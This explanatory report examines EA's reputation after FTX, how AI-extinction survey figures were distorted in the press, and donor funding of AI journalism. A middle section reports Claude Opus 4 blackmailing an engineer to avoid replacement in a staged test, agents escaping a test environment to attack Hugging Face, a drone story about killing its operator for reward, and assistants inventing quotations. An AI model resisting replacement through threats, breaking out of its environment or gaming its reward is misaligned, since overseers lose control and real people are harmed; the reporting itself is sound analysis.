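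|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 2.6% | 6.7% | not compared here |
| July to September 2024 | under 1% | 1–2% | 64% / 9% |
| February to April 2025 | about 1% or less | 1–2% | 57% / 7% |

The apparent fall in awareness after 2022 is hard to believe, given how much the press wrote about FTX. It more likely reflects a change in sampling or in how the team judged the explanations. Rethink Priorities describes awareness as about the same as in its earlier assessments. In 2024, about as many people claimed to know MacAskill as claimed to know a fictitious person, "Jim Spacer".

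Rethink Priorities reported that, among the few people who had heard of effective altruism (EA) in 2025, 65–70% viewed it favourably and 20–28% unfavourably. Those who also knew of FTX rated it lower, at 4.4 against 5.6 under the strict standard. These figures need care. In the 2024 survey, the nine respondents who mentioned FTX when explaining EA all disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of everyone who disliked it. Anyone who linked EA to FTX also met the strict standard automatically, so the group that met it leans towards people who learned of EA through the scandal.

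Ben West, then interim managing director of CEA, had argued that the damage was small. His *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) gathered the surveys available seven months after the collapse. About 99% of Americans who knew of EA did not mention FTX. Of 233 university students who had encountered EA, only 13 brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what EA meant or where they had heard of it.

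Readers objected that asking people what EA means does not reveal whether they think less of it, and one commenter proposed asking directly about concerns. Another pointed out that the people who matter most to the movement, such as machine learning researchers and technology workers, could be far more hostile than students or the general public. Satisfaction inside the movement had fallen. Jamie Elsey of Rethink Priorities calculated that, of 951 members who rated their satisfaction before and after FTX, 43% gave a lower score afterwards and 4% a higher one. That October, an anonymous forum user compiled figures on the movement's activity and found a broad decline.

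West kept to his view and, after the OpenAI affair, informally checked it by searching Twitter for "effective altruism". He found no mention of FTX until the 36th post. A critic ran a similar search, counted three mentions in the first ten posts, and noted that every top Google result for "Effective Altruism OpenAI" brought up FTX. West had sorted the posts by "top", which seems to favour accounts the user already follows. When he sorted by "latest", he found no mention in 40 posts. The searches were too small and too personalised to settle anything, and West doubted that they measured the right thing. The critic had shown that journalists kept mentioning FTX, but West was asking whether the mentions changed anyone's mind.

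### Why press tone and public opinion diverge

Hostile coverage can't change the opinions of people who don't read it. In 2025, about one in five Americans said they knew of Bankman-Fried, but only one or two in a hundred could say something recognisable about EA. Most people who followed his trial seem to have seen it as a crypto story.

People also tend to form a view of an organisation only when they need one. A student deciding whether to join an EA group, or a Senate aide deciding whether to take a Horizon fellow, will look it up and find the Politico and FTX stories. A survey of all adults will mostly miss views formed this way. This is the best argument against West's reassurance, and the movement's own figures support it somewhat, since engagement with CEA's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024 while the surveys showed little change in opinion.

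Opinion of EA can also change without press coverage. Among people who had never heard of EA, the share who liked the short description of it fell by seven points between 2024 and 2025, most sharply among Republicans. They hadn't heard of EA, so coverage of it can't have been the direct cause. They may have changed their minds about charity, or about AI, which the description mentioned.

Tess Newton Palmer, who runs communications at CEA, has another explanation for the negative tone online. She wrote in 2026 that critical posts spread further than favourable ones, and that the same few frames recur in coverage of whatever story is in the news that week. She says favourable coverage appears in sections on careers, philanthropy and research, which fewer people share. She gave no figures, though the pattern fits the OpenAI stories, which brought up FTX a year after its collapse.

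### CEA's brand work and "The Altruists"

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) made improving the movement's reputation one of its main aims for 2025. It later reported that its efforts outside the movement had "not yet translated into impactful outcomes". Its communications team began the year with one full-time employee, aimed for seven and ended with three. Its social media following grew by 15%, and Robinson thought that morale among effective altruists was much better. Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey suggested that the brand had stabilised, but CEA sensibly did not claim the credit, since the survey was over by April.

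Coverage changes slowly, and an anecdote from Robinson helps to explain why. Early in 2025 a journalist told him that they wanted to write that EA wasn't dead, but didn't have the data. By the end of the year CEA could report that the number of people using its programmes had grown by 20–25%. Even so, Newton Palmer said in 2026 that her larger team had pitched stories steadily and placed only a few.

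The team spent much of that year preparing for the release of "The Altruists", an eight-part Netflix drama about Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive and at times his girlfriend. It came out on 19 November 2026. CEA redesigned the movement's website for the newcomers it expected. One commenter on the EA Forum thread *About The Altruists, the Netflix series on FTX* suggested paying film influencers to cover the show and sending journalists a press kit. Another forum user proposed buying adverts before each episode.

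Researchers can correct little in a drama like *The Altruists*, which mixes facts with what the Los Angeles Times' *'The Altruists' dramatizes how a nerdy couple triggered a massive financial fraud* (2026) calls "great tracts of invented dialogue and imagined feelings." The series blames the fraud mainly on a bad romance. It may also be generous to the couple's ideals. TheWrap's *'The Altruists' Review* (2026) says that it shows them as true believers and that court documents make this questionable. According to The Journal's *Is The Altruists on Netflix worth watching?* (2026), the series at first treats them as young idealists, then shows them using their cleverness to justify what they do.

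Some of the reviews misdescribed the movement. The Los Angeles Times said its motto is "earn to give", but that is one of many career options, and EA advisers now recommend it less often. The Daily Beast's *This Crypto-Bro Nightmare Is Your Next Netflix Obsession* described the philosophy as amassing a fortune to do good. CEA could fairly ask both outlets for a correction. TheWrap called EA "very smarmy", which is an opinion, but defined it correctly.

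## How errors enter reports on AI safety research

A finding about AI loses detail at every step from paper to headline, starting when the researchers shorten their own paper into an abstract or a blog post. People tend to leave out the conditions of a test, the number of people a percentage is based on, the uncertainty, and the name of whoever made the claim. The resulting story can be more or less alarming than the research.

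### How 81 people became "half of AI researchers"

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 about what they expect from the technology. Katja Grace leads the surveys, and journalists and campaigners often quote the surveys' figures on human extinction.

In the summer of 2022 her team wrote to 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. To keep the survey short, the team put most questions to a random subset of the group. One question, which 559 people answered, asked them to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Another, which 149 people answered, asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly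 permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A third, which 162 different people answered, asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome.

The median answer was 5% for the first two questions and 10% for the third. The higher median for the third is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could end in catastrophe. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, suggested that the people in the two groups differed slightly by chance and that the true median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

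She reported the numbers correctly in her post, but she headed them "P(doom)" and wrote about the chance of "human extinction", mentioning disempowerment only in footnotes. Humanity could be disempowered without going extinct, so the researcher herself made the first simplification.

The technology critic Tristan Harris told audiences that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they cannot control AI. That half was 81 of the 162 people who answered the question. In March 2023, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked New York Times readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10% chance of a crash. Their guest essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, mentioned disempowerment in brackets but attributed the result to a survey of over 700 academics and researchers, as if all of them had answered that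 question. The technology site Stuff (2023) repeated both the sentence about the survey and the aeroplane comparison.

The brackets soon disappeared. In April 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark wrote in a TIME opinion piece, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, that "half of AI researchers give AI at least 10% chance of causing human extinction". Futurism then repeated the sentence in a news story. BroBible's headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, dropped the 10% as well. Read literally, the headline's figure of half is too low. About three quarters of respondents to the broad question thought AI could cause an extremely bad outcome, since only a quarter put the chance at zero.

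Harris and Tegmark could have defended saying that "about half of those who answered" gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, since 48% of the 559 people who answered that question did. The words "AI researchers" are too broad, because 83% of the people Grace's team contacted never replied and the list covered only two conferences. The wrong denominator has also persisted. The If Anyone Builds It campaign's page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* gives the 48% correctly but attributes it to "738 attendees" of the conferences, when the people surveyed were authors and 559 of them answered the question.

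### How critics reached "4 percent"

In May 2023 Mathias Sundin of Warp News, a site for optimistic technology news, published a rebuttal titled *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023). He divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted and reported a response rate of 4%. He also divided 162 by the 738 people who took part and called the resulting 22% low too.

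Both calculations treat people who never saw the question as people who declined to answer it. The relevant response rate is the 17% for the survey as a whole. AI Impacts assigned the question at random, and respondents rarely skip questions they see. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, reports that in the 2023 survey, which worked the same way, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The 162 people who answered are therefore a fair sample of the 738 respondents, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the share of all respondents who would have given at least 10% was probably between 42% and 58%.

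Sundin was right about much of the rest. He noticed that the figure of 700 was inflated, and he pointed out that campaigners had chosen the version of the question with the higher median. He also showed that they ignored another result in the same data: the average respondent gave a 24% chance to an extremely good outcome and 14% to an extremely bad one. He objected that nobody has built the aeroplane or has a blueprint for it.

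But his headline makes the same mistake as the claim he was attacking. The views of the 83% who didn't respond are unknown, so the low response rate cannot show that half of AI researchers *don't* see a 10% risk.

### One survey, several values of "5%"

For the 2023 survey, Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in any of six venues, and paid respondents $50 each. This time 2,778 people, or 15%, replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results of both years in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

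| Year | Outcome the question asked about | Answers | Median chance | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% | not compared here |
| 2022 | The same, through loss of control | 162 | 10% | 50% |
| 2023 | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
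| 2023 | The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 2023 | The same as the general version, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The median does not show how widely their answers differed.

Reporters mostly wrote about the 5% figure. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, presents the median of thousands of widely varying guesses as a joint announcement by researchers. The story opens with a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable" and wipe out humanity, but the median answer to the question about loss of control was 10%. It later reports that about half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance, although in the paper they gave extremely bad outcomes at least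 a 5% chance. Gizmodo did quote the researchers' warning that such predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth.

Two of the mistakes made the result look milder than it was. IT Brew (2024) joked with relief that experts had "only offered an average estimate of 5%", and IFLScience called the same figure the mean. The 5% was the median, but most readers take "average" to be the mean. A minority of very high guesses pulls the mean up without moving the median, and on the question about overall impact the mean was 9%, nearly double.

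Another mistake comes from the paper itself. In one passage Grace and colleagues write that 41% to 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but in the abstract and elsewhere they write "at least". Only "at least" can be right, because if 51% of people had gone above 10% on the loss-of-control question, its median could not have been 10%. Many people answer such questions with exactly 10%, so the difference is large. IFLScience quoted the wrong version word for word, which is hardly the reporter's fault.

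### Is the survey itself slanted?

Some researchers think the survey was nearly useless, which would make errors in covering it matter less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their objections in 2024. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from a "doomer" perspective, and he disliked having to assume that machines will one day be better than humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the conferences on AI ethics. The article also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from Open Philanthropy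 and other backers of effective altruism.

Grace told the magazine that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against it. Her *FAQ* of October 2025 says that the survey invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have left in protest at the extinction questions. She also argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then introduce bias to please the funder.

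Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer was 5%, the same as everybody else's, so worried enthusiasts did not produce the headline number. The comparison doesn't show what the 85% who never replied believe. Dietterich, for example, did not take part because of his opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that people like him might make up a tenth of those who don't reply, though Grace thinks that unlikely.

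Dietterich's objection to the assumption about superhuman machines applies to the question about overall impact, but not to the three extinction questions, which don't include that assumption and have medians that are no lower. His doubt that respondents carry out any careful risk analysis is harder to answer, and Grace agrees that readers should treat the figures as rough estimates. Different methods also give very different numbers. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues describe, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (somebody with a proven record of accurate predictions) put it at 0.38%. Some respondents in that study gave answers nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that this has happened only once, as far as she knows.

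She also concedes that the question covered more than extinction. The researchers widened it on purpose, because they cared about any outcome that amounts to humanity losing power over its future. Some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction, so literal extinction may account for a small part of the answers. She accepts that the shorthand "risk of extinction" can mislead, but her own paper uses it in a section headed "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?"

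Scientific American asserts in its headline that the survey exaggerates, but the line below reads "may have been biased", and the critics quoted in the article suspect bias without measuring any. A headline that matched the article would have kept the "may".

Some doubts came from within effective altruism. When Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) was posted on the movement's forum, a commenter warned against citing work with methodological problems because its results are compelling to people who won't dig into them. The commenter made a good suggestion, which was to invite 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and pay them more. This could raise the response rate for less money.

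Another survey shows how much the results depend on the question. A team at University College London (UCL) asked over 4,000 AI researchers what keeps them up at night. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". Grace's FAQ compares her survey with one by O'Donovan and colleagues, which seems to be the UCL study, and gives its response rate as 4%. The figure that Sundin wrongly attributed to AI Impacts may therefore be roughly right for the UCL survey. The UCL and AI Impacts results can both be true, because someone can give catastrophe a 5% chance and still worry more about fake news. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% thought AI-made misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern.

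### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. By then extinction was in the headlines because Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

Some of the coverage was very good. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from a Hungarian financial news site, reported that the team had written to 19,874 addresses, that 10% replied, and that 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. On the general question the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The article explained that the question covered more than extinction and that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies. It also explained that the answers were more than 18 months old on publication, which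 matters because a reader could easily take them for a reaction to the events of 2026.

Such details take little space, though lack of space is a common excuse for leaving them out. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech technology story mostly about something else, gave the survey date, the wording about disempowerment, the mean, the median, the number of answers (1,489) and the response rate in three sentences.

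In the new result, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, so a headline writer could mistakenly announce that researchers' fear of extinction has doubled. But with the three versions of the question combined, the share who gave at least 10% rose only from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Because people answer in round numbers, the median can jump when a small shift takes that share past half. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania instead used the spread of answers. He reported that a quarter were at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%, and concluded that the field cannot agree on anything. That disagreement is probably the most useful thing in the data for a non-expert.

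The media cover smaller polls the same way, though the evidence is weaker. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced AI. A month later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of those questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping it. If this is the same poll, the second figure presumably also counts those who want to stop it. With only 103 respondents, either figure could be off by nine or ten points.

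### Who gave the 10%?

Another 10% figure was in the news that September. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10%. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly, but the summary at the top credits Hubinger's estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the period to "this decade", which would end about six years sooner. Coxon had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, so whoever produced the summary seems to have combined Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's number.

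Hubinger's 10% also refers to something different from the survey's figure. He meant extinction within ten years, while the survey's general question has no deadline and includes disempowerment.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. It notes that influential figures had given similar estimates for years, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the figure at 10% to 20%. That makes a publicity stunt less likely, though sincere estimates can also bring publicity.

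### Anthropic's blackmail test

Anthropic had faced this suspicion before. In May 2025 it released a model called Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document reporting its tests of the model. In one test, researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it invented emails implying that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It made this threat in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values.

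Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. It added that the model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% rate therefore applies only to that scenario and is not evidence of how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

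TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both articles explained the fictional company and the forced choice, so anyone who read past the headline had most of the facts. The BBC's wording is defensible, since the researchers did in effect tell the model that it would be removed. TechCrunch's wording suggests that real engineers tried to switch off a real system and met resistance. This is false and easy to check, so the headline counts as misreporting even though the article does not.

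Critics charged that Anthropic had staged the scenario for effect. They argued that researchers wrote a script with one dramatic ending, and that a company that sells itself on safety profits when the public is frightened. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute made a more careful criticism of the wider field in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI to the ape language studies of the 1960s and 1970s, whose researchers relied on anecdotes and read human abilities into animals.

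Anthropic replied that it deliberately builds extreme scenarios to find failures before they happen in real use. Its June 2025 follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment*, ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers. Leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI also blackmailed in most runs of the main scenario, but Anthropic wrote that it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the model was merely playing along with an obvious fiction. But what a model writes about its beliefs may be a poor guide to what drives its behaviour.

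The test was staged, as crash tests are, and that is not a flaw. Reports of it become misleading when they present it as a real incident. Critics have a stronger case when they object to inferring what models want from one scripted scenario. Anthropic could have weakened that case by giving equal prominence to runs in which the model had other options.

The label "only a test" can also mislead, because agents in a test can attack a real company. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models. According to SMARTmania, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, mainly to learn how the test scored them. The Los Angeles Times described a swarm that "hacked into a rival company to solve a problem" and left out the test, which explains what the agents were after.

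### The killer drone

In the blackmail case a researcher could point to the system card, but the error in the killer drone story came from the original source. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone trained in simulation to destroy missile sites, earning points for each one. He said the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes told it to hold fire. When its trainers penalised killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

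The society published Hamilton's remarks in a summary of the conference, and about a week later they spread around the world. Vice's headline was "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

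Reporters had accurately quoted a senior officer from a respectable source, but the story was false. A call to the Air Force before publication would have stopped it, as would asking Hamilton when the simulation took place and who ran it. The story was probably also easier to believe because it was so neat. AI safety researchers had long used similar examples to explain how a system can earn its reward in ways its designers never intended. A real case would have been valuable evidence, which was a reason to check it more carefully.

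### Quotations invented by AI tools

Language models can now introduce errors into news stories even when every source has spoken carefully. A model produces text that is likely to follow from what it has been given, so a reporter who asks for the best quotations from a page may get sentences that the page's author could have written but didn't. Ars Technica published invented quotations from the engineer Scott Shambaugh this way. A reporter at the Cody Enterprise, a Wyoming newspaper, used AI to help write stories that quoted people, including the state's governor, as saying things they had not said. He resigned in August 2024 after a competitor noticed that some of the quotations sounded strange.

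In a study published in February 2025, BBC journalists gave four AI assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) access to the BBC's website and asked them 100 questions about the news. Of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article. The products have changed since, so the rate today may be quite different.

Language models can easily invent quotations from researchers, many of whom have published a great deal that a model can imitate. An invented sentence about alignment will sound like its supposed author and may even express an opinion the author holds, so an editor who knows the subject will not catch it by judging whether it seems right. Searching the original page for the exact words takes a few seconds and catches nearly all invented quotations.

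## Who pays for reporting on AI

Some errors in coverage of AI research got into print because nobody working on the story had the knowledge or time to catch them. A reporter who covers only AI would catch more of them, but many newsrooms can't afford one, and donors have begun to pay instead. The donors behind the best-known programme worry about AI catastrophe, and some were early investors in Anthropic. Critics therefore suspect them of buying frightening coverage.

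### From donor to story

Donors' money for AI reporting usually passes through a nonprofit, which pays a reporter's salary or the cost of one story, or gives a newsroom money to hire its own staff. The outlet's editors assign and edit the work as they would any other. The outlet may add a line to the article disclosing the grant. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account of this funding, quotes a typical one: "This story was supported by a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism."

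Many nonprofit newsrooms have rules about donors' influence on coverage. AJI, the institute behind the Washington news site NOTUS, follows the standards of the Institute for Nonprofit News, under which an outlet keeps a "firewall" between its coverage decisions and its revenue. Donors may pay for coverage of a particular topic but get no right to review or influence it. A donor may therefore properly fund more reporting on AI, but people disagree about how much else about the coverage that funding determines.

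### The Tarbell Center

Cillian Crosson founded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in 2022, after taking part in a nonprofit incubator. The center grew out of Training for Good, an effective altruist training group he had co-founded.

The Tarbell Center's main programme is a one-year fellowship, which its *Fellowship* describes as three months of training in AI and journalism, then nine months as a reporter in a newsroom. For 2027–28, fellows will earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, $115,000 to $135,000. In 2025 the top stipend for early-career fellows was $70,000. Past hosts include TIME, Bloomberg, the Guardian, NBC News, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. The programme had seven fellows in 2024, 16 in 2025 and, by one critic's count, 24 in autumn 2026.

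Tarbell also pays for single stories, with grants of $1,000 to $20,000 (Otoibhi, 2026, *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting*). It supports senior writers through residencies and publishes its own newsletter, Transformer.

In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would give newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027. A year earlier it had planned a $500,000 pilot for 2026, but the first two grants alone exceeded that. NPR's Power and Influence team received $250,000, and "Machine Gods", a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with NPR, received $480,000. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the priorities, which include investigations of leading AI companies and of lobbying, AI policy, China, jobs and AI's "transformative potential". Recipients keep control of all editorial decisions.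 When NPR (2026) announced the show, Roose complained that most AI coverage is either cheerleading or doomsaying.

The grant database of Manifund, a funding platform, lists about $26 million in donations to Tarbell since 2022. The figures below come from the database's page *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*.

| Funder | Amount, 2022–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
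| Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk | $150,000 | 1% |
| Seven small donors | $39,193 | under 1% |

Manifund's database omits Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, which Tarbell lists among supporters who have given at least $1 million. If Longview's money came separately from the listed grants, the true total is at least $27 million and Coefficient's share is at most about 86%. Manifund also still counts $28,650 that Tarbell returned in September 2026 to protest Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison, the former chief executive of Alameda.

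Most of the money is recent. Amuse on X's *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?* says Coefficient made a single grant of $16.8 million in February 2026. That may be why Fox News, in August, still put Coefficient's total at just over $4.7 million.

In 2023, Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $999,000 for the fellowship under its programme for "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction." Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* reproduces the grant text. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center wrote that advanced AI could arrive in 5 to 20 years and might bring bioterrorism, loss of control or mass unemployment. It wanted newsrooms to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change.

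### Choosing the writer

The critics' best argument is that funders can shape coverage by choosing which reporters to fund, without interfering in any story. Amuse on X's *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It* calls this "selection power". A wealthy patron who commissions only painters whose work he already likes can fill the galleries with one kind of picture without telling anyone what to paint. The newsletter is fiercely partisan, but the argument is good, because an editorial firewall protects a story only after somebody has chosen the reporter.

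Tarbell screens both the reporters and the stories it funds. Fellowship applicants take a work test and an interview with Tarbell before any newsroom interviews them. Reporters seeking a grant for one story must describe their past work and the story they propose. Tarbell lists the topics it wants and prefers projects meant for established, influential publications. According to Amuse on X, Tarbell's grant criteria also count "catalyzing policy change" as a success. A list of topics can tilt coverage even if every reporter is fair, since someone who spends nine months investigating AI companies will find more wrongdoing than someone who reviews their products.

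Newsrooms are also short of money, which makes a free reporter hard to refuse. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on a Tarbell fellow. The conservative paper argues that a donor-funded reporter can join a newsroom just as others are losing their jobs.

Tarbell responds that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment." That distinction is hard to apply. In the fundraising appeal, Tarbell said journalists are sceptical about AI risk largely because they have not engaged deeply with the evidence. Interviewers who believe this could easily mistake a well-informed sceptic for a badly informed one, even if they try to be fair. Tarbell could address the objection by publishing how many sceptics apply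 and how many it accepts.

The outlets make the final choice of fellow, which somewhat limits Tarbell's power. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that fellows work under the outlet's editors, though none would discuss them on the record. Crosson told him that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Tani found that some of the fellows' stories were positive about AI and that others criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still advised editors to think twice before taking on reporters paid by a group with an ideological view. Semafor, his employer, had hosted a fellow but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

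Some outlets now pay these reporters themselves. The newsletter Understanding AI took over the salary of Kai Williams, whom Tarbell had supported, according to its post *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*. Tarbell reported in 2025 that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Editors who pay a former fellow from their own budgets presumably think the work is good, though they could share the fellow's slant.

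The money may also make stories more accurate. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the Tarbell journalists who contacted him had usually read the paper, asked more critical questions than their senior colleagues and made far fewer factual errors. He wrote this while recommending a $10,000 donation, and he was describing only the reporters who had contacted him. But a fellow could report every number in the AI Impacts survey correctly and still slant the coverage by writing about extinction more often than the subject deserves.

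The donors may also be paying for coverage that would have appeared anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and reviews charities for donors, called Tarbell's work useful but wasn't sure that people trying to report on AI need fellowships, because there is more technology reporting every day.

### What readers are told

In the autumn of 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had legally threatened nonprofits that criticised it. A Tarbell fellow wrote the story, and one of the nonprofits in it was the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the author, but not about the reporting, and NBC quietly added a disclosure.

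The institute's $150,000 is less than 1% of Tarbell's recorded income, and nothing suggests that it influenced the story. But readers of the first version would have assumed that the reporter had no tie to any group in it, which was false and easy to check. The omission was a small piece of misreporting, and OpenAI was right to ask for the disclosure. Crosson replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. That criticism is fair, but the story still needed the disclosure.

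The complaints grew louder in November 2026, during a scandal over an affair between Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and a woman whom newspapers had linked to Chinese intelligence. On 9 November Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, called on Huang to resign. He did so three days later, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. By then the Wall Street Journal had conceded that the woman's alleged links might be only circumstantial, according to Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), a partisan article about Tarbell's part in the coverage.

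Tarbell's critics see a conflict of interest. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune funds Coefficient, also invested. Anthropic wanted tight controls on chip exports to China, and Nvidia fought them. The newsletter Transformer names Coefficient as its main funder in its *Editorial standards and ethics* and asserts its independence from all its funders. It also promises to disclose when it reports on a funder, but Nvidia isn't one, so Hashim's article carried no note. The promise doesn't cover companies that Tarbell's funders have invested in, or those companies' rivals. A sentence under the article disclosing the funders' investments in Anthropic would have addressed this.

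The critics' evidence of a campaign is much weaker. Kevin Bass, a researcher tracing Anthropic's backers, counted 16 articles about Huang by current Tarbell fellows at seven outlets. Amuse on X emphasized that fellows at four outlets published on the same day. But Huang's downfall was an enormous story that most reporters covering AI would have written about, and neither count includes articles by reporters Tarbell didn't pay. Freedom Bunker concedes that no grant record ties money to a particular article and that the New York Times, not a Tarbell grantee, broke the story. Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", and he urged every leading laboratory, including Anthropic, to slow down.

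Amuse on X makes one better point, that Tarbell fellows at USA Today and The Dispatch quoted the same expert, whose foundation also lists Coefficient among its supporters. Readers won't learn from a note about the reporter's salary that the independent expert shares a funder with the reporter.

Disclosure in the Huang stories was uneven. The Dispatch's fellow had a line in his biography naming Tarbell. "Machine Gods", which gave five of its first 11 episodes to the affair, credited Tarbell at the end of at least two of them. Newton told listeners that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

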